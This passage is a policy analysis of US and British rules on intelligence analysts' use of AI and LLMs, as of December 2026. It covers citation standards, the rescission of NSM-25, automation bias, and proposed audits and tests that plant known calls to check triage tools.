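In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard on citing open sources. Federal News Network reported that it includes instructions for intelligence officers on citing classification models and generative AI, and that it replaces a 2017 text that was not public. According to MeriTalk, the standard covers assessments that draw on every kind of source, among other products. Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence, called it "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

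A citation could help a reviewer a good deal if it included the analyst's prompt, because "explain why this is an exercise" and "list possible reasons for this movement" invite very different answers. Babel Street, which writes about open-source intelligence for users of the standard, has an example AI citation on its website that seems to quote the prompt, but this is weak evidence of what agencies do.

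The standard has two limits as a safeguard for competing analysis. It covers public and commercially available information, so it doesn't clearly apply to an LLM that summarises intercepted calls. And a citation shows where a sentence came from, but not which reports or hypotheses the software left out. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said in 2026 that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output.

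In section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Congress separately required the director to set minimum guidelines for monitoring AI models, documenting them for auditors, testing them for vulnerability to attack and retiring those that perform poorly. A December 2025 amendment added testing standards in proportion to risk. It gives machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of common uses, all of which have answers that a tester can check. The section does not require anyone to test whether a tool narrows an analyst's hypotheses or discourages dissent.

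The same 2025 law may make agencies' errors more alike. It gave officials until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse, and it directs agencies to promote sharing code and models. Sharing saves money, and a good shared tool can be worth using even if it leads agencies to make the same errors. But the law does not require anyone to check whether agencies that share a model begin to make the same mistakes. It also calls for contract terms that encourage competition among suppliers, which might preserve some variety.

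### Which rules still stand

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its companion framework, both issued in October 2024, came closest to addressing automation bias directly. The framework prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. It also directed agencies to guard against over-reliance on AI, including automation bias, in high-impact uses.

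President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that the new memorandum rescinds the old one "and associated guidance". The companion framework is the most obvious example of such guidance, so it is very probably no longer in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change more cautiously, as revoking "certain restrictions".

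| Text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2004 Act | Still the legal basis for Directive 203 |
| Directive 203 on analytic standards | On ODNI's archived list; policies under review |
| Directive 505 on AI | The same, but it relies on the 2024 framework |
| ICS 206-01 on citation | On the same list, under Directive 206 |
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m on AI policies | Law, last amended in December 2025 |
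| National Security Memorandum 25 | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| October 2024 framework | Very probably rescinded with it |

An archived copy of ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, from July 2026 carries a notice that ODNI is reviewing its policies for compliance with executive direction. Such reviews can lead ODNI to withdraw directives, as it did in January 2025 with those on diversity and on gender identity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI has also had three heads in 2026. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* reports that Gabbard resigned in May, Bill Pulte served as acting director, and the Senate then confirmed Jay Clayton.

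Directive 505 still requires a risk framework that incorporates, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in the 2024 texts, although the president has withdrawn their source. An agency could therefore justify either keeping those practices or dropping them. Even before June, agencies could grant themselves waivers from the minimum practices, provided they reported each one to the community's chief AI officer, normally within three days.

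NSPM-11 has four aims, summarised in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. AI must be reliable and controllable, and agencies may not use it to censor speech, "embed ideological bias" or conduct unlawful surveillance. But even an LLM with no ideological slant can anchor an analyst on the wrong explanation. The memorandum also orders a new policy on governing AI, and ODNI has been working on its own standards, which Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes as intended to speed adoption. A few lines in these texts could restore both lost protections.

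### British practice and an international promise

Britain's reforms also followed the intelligence failure over Iraq. Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction found a case for structured challenge, such as a devil's advocate or red team, to overcome preconceptions. The government then created a professional head of intelligence analysis to raise standards across departments. The Ministry of Defence publishes a red teaming handbook, last revised in 2021, with methods for exposing assumptions and testing arguments.

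The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war found in 2016 that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues Britain's main intelligence assessments, nor policymakers had examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Challenging assessments is meant to catch this kind of omission. This one happened before Butler's reforms, so it isn't evidence that they failed. To show that the reforms work, the government would need to record how often a challenge adds a hypothesis or changes a judgement.

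The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied "AI-enriched" intelligence in 2024 for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its researchers thought AI was valuable to analysts but warned that it can add to the uncertainty already in intelligence. They recommended guidance on communicating that uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

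Training decision-makers is also useful, because a minister who receives an assessment labelled "AI-assisted" has to know what to ask next. Accreditation has the same weakness as an audit under Directive 505, since it certifies the tool and not how analysts use it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they can mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a state could nominally comply just by recording that people attended training.

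### McMahon's amendment to Directive 203

McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst who wrote his paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, wants ODNI to add a passage on generative AI to the rule on objectivity. It would require analysts to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

McMahon says a tool should cite sources so that an analyst can reproduce its findings, and should keep facts separate from interpretation. If a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those actions before suggesting that he was trying to evade surveillance. When it offers an alternative, it should explain why the alternative is less persuasive than the main judgement. McMahon proposes these as requirements to test and gives no test results.

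The amendment would usefully settle whether Directive 203 applies to LLMs. But an analyst who has adopted an LLM's answer can usually explain it, because the LLM has supplied the reasons. She might also sincerely believe she had checked it, just as the pilots remembered cues that had not been there. A timestamped judgement from before she opened the draft would be much better evidence of independence.

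McMahon's wording also covers only analysts' judgements, not the large volume of data that AI may have processed beforehand. This keeps the rule practical, since analysts often can't tell where AI was used in that processing. It also leaves triage uncovered, as it is now.

He suggests that ODNI also set up a standing working group, an AI literacy programme and a pre-mortem. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a failure in advance and work out its causes. One committee would write scenarios in which agencies use AI during a crisis, and another would ask how the AI could contribute to a failure. The exercise is cheap and might expose problems that an accuracy test would miss. One could judge its effect by asking which tools an agency had changed, delayed or refused because of it.

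### Pfaff's five recommendations

In a 2026 note in *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff recommends that agencies mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts, enforce requirements for dissent and alternative analysis, and use several models alongside human judgement. She also recommends that they train analysts in AI's faults, keep audit logs and review failures. She reports no trial of these measures, so the case for each depends on experiments done elsewhere.

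Marking AI-generated text would help a dissenter find out what she is arguing against and help a reader notice that two agencies used the same software. It probably won't make analysts check more. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly reduce errors in the flight experiments, and a label that appears on nearly every assessment soon stops being informative. An agency could test its labels by giving a reviewer ten paragraphs and seeing whether the labels let her trace each one to its prompt, its sources and the analyst's own changes.

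If an agency requires a dissenting paragraph in every assessment, analysts will have to write one even when nobody disagrees. Sincere dissent seems to stimulate better thinking than assigned criticism, so the agency would do better to require an opportunity to dissent, with time to use it and a written answer from the lead author. It could then count how often an objection changed a judgement and compare the later careers of dissenters, including those who were wrong, with the careers of similar colleagues.

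Using several models will help less than it seems to, because leading models share many errors. An agency could formally comply with a requirement to use several models by buying licences from three companies, but to serve the requirement's purpose it would compare the models' errors on its own past questions and keep the combination that most often catches a serious mistake.

The evidence for training is mixed. It did not reduce omission errors in the flight experiments, and trained physicians still adopted an LLM's mistakes. Directive 203 already requires annual training on its standards, and agencies could quickly add AI to that course. To test the training, they could compare how many planted errors trained and untrained analysts catch, including cases where the software leaves out an important report. This would be a better measure than completion rates, which show only attendance.

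Audits are the most promising of the five, if they cover more than known failures. An after-action review can show why a service missed an invasion, but it tends to make the missed evidence look more obvious than it was. Reviewers would need to examine successful assessments the same way to learn whether analysts had the same habits in those cases.

Finding omissions by random sampling takes a lot of work. Suppose a triage tool leaves 9,000 calls unread and nine of them are important. An auditor who listens to 300 of them at random has about a 26 percent chance of hearing at least one of the nine important calls. To have a 95 percent chance, she would have to listen to about 2,550.

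Planting calls takes less work. The agency could add 50 realistic calls that it knows to be important and count how many the tool ranks high enough for analysts to reach. If it ranks 40 of them high enough, it probably does the same for between 67 and 89 percent of all calls of that kind. The agency would have to include calls that point to unpopular explanations, such as the one in which the officers complain about fuel for the journey home. An analyst could then use the result to decide how much weight to give the absence of a report.
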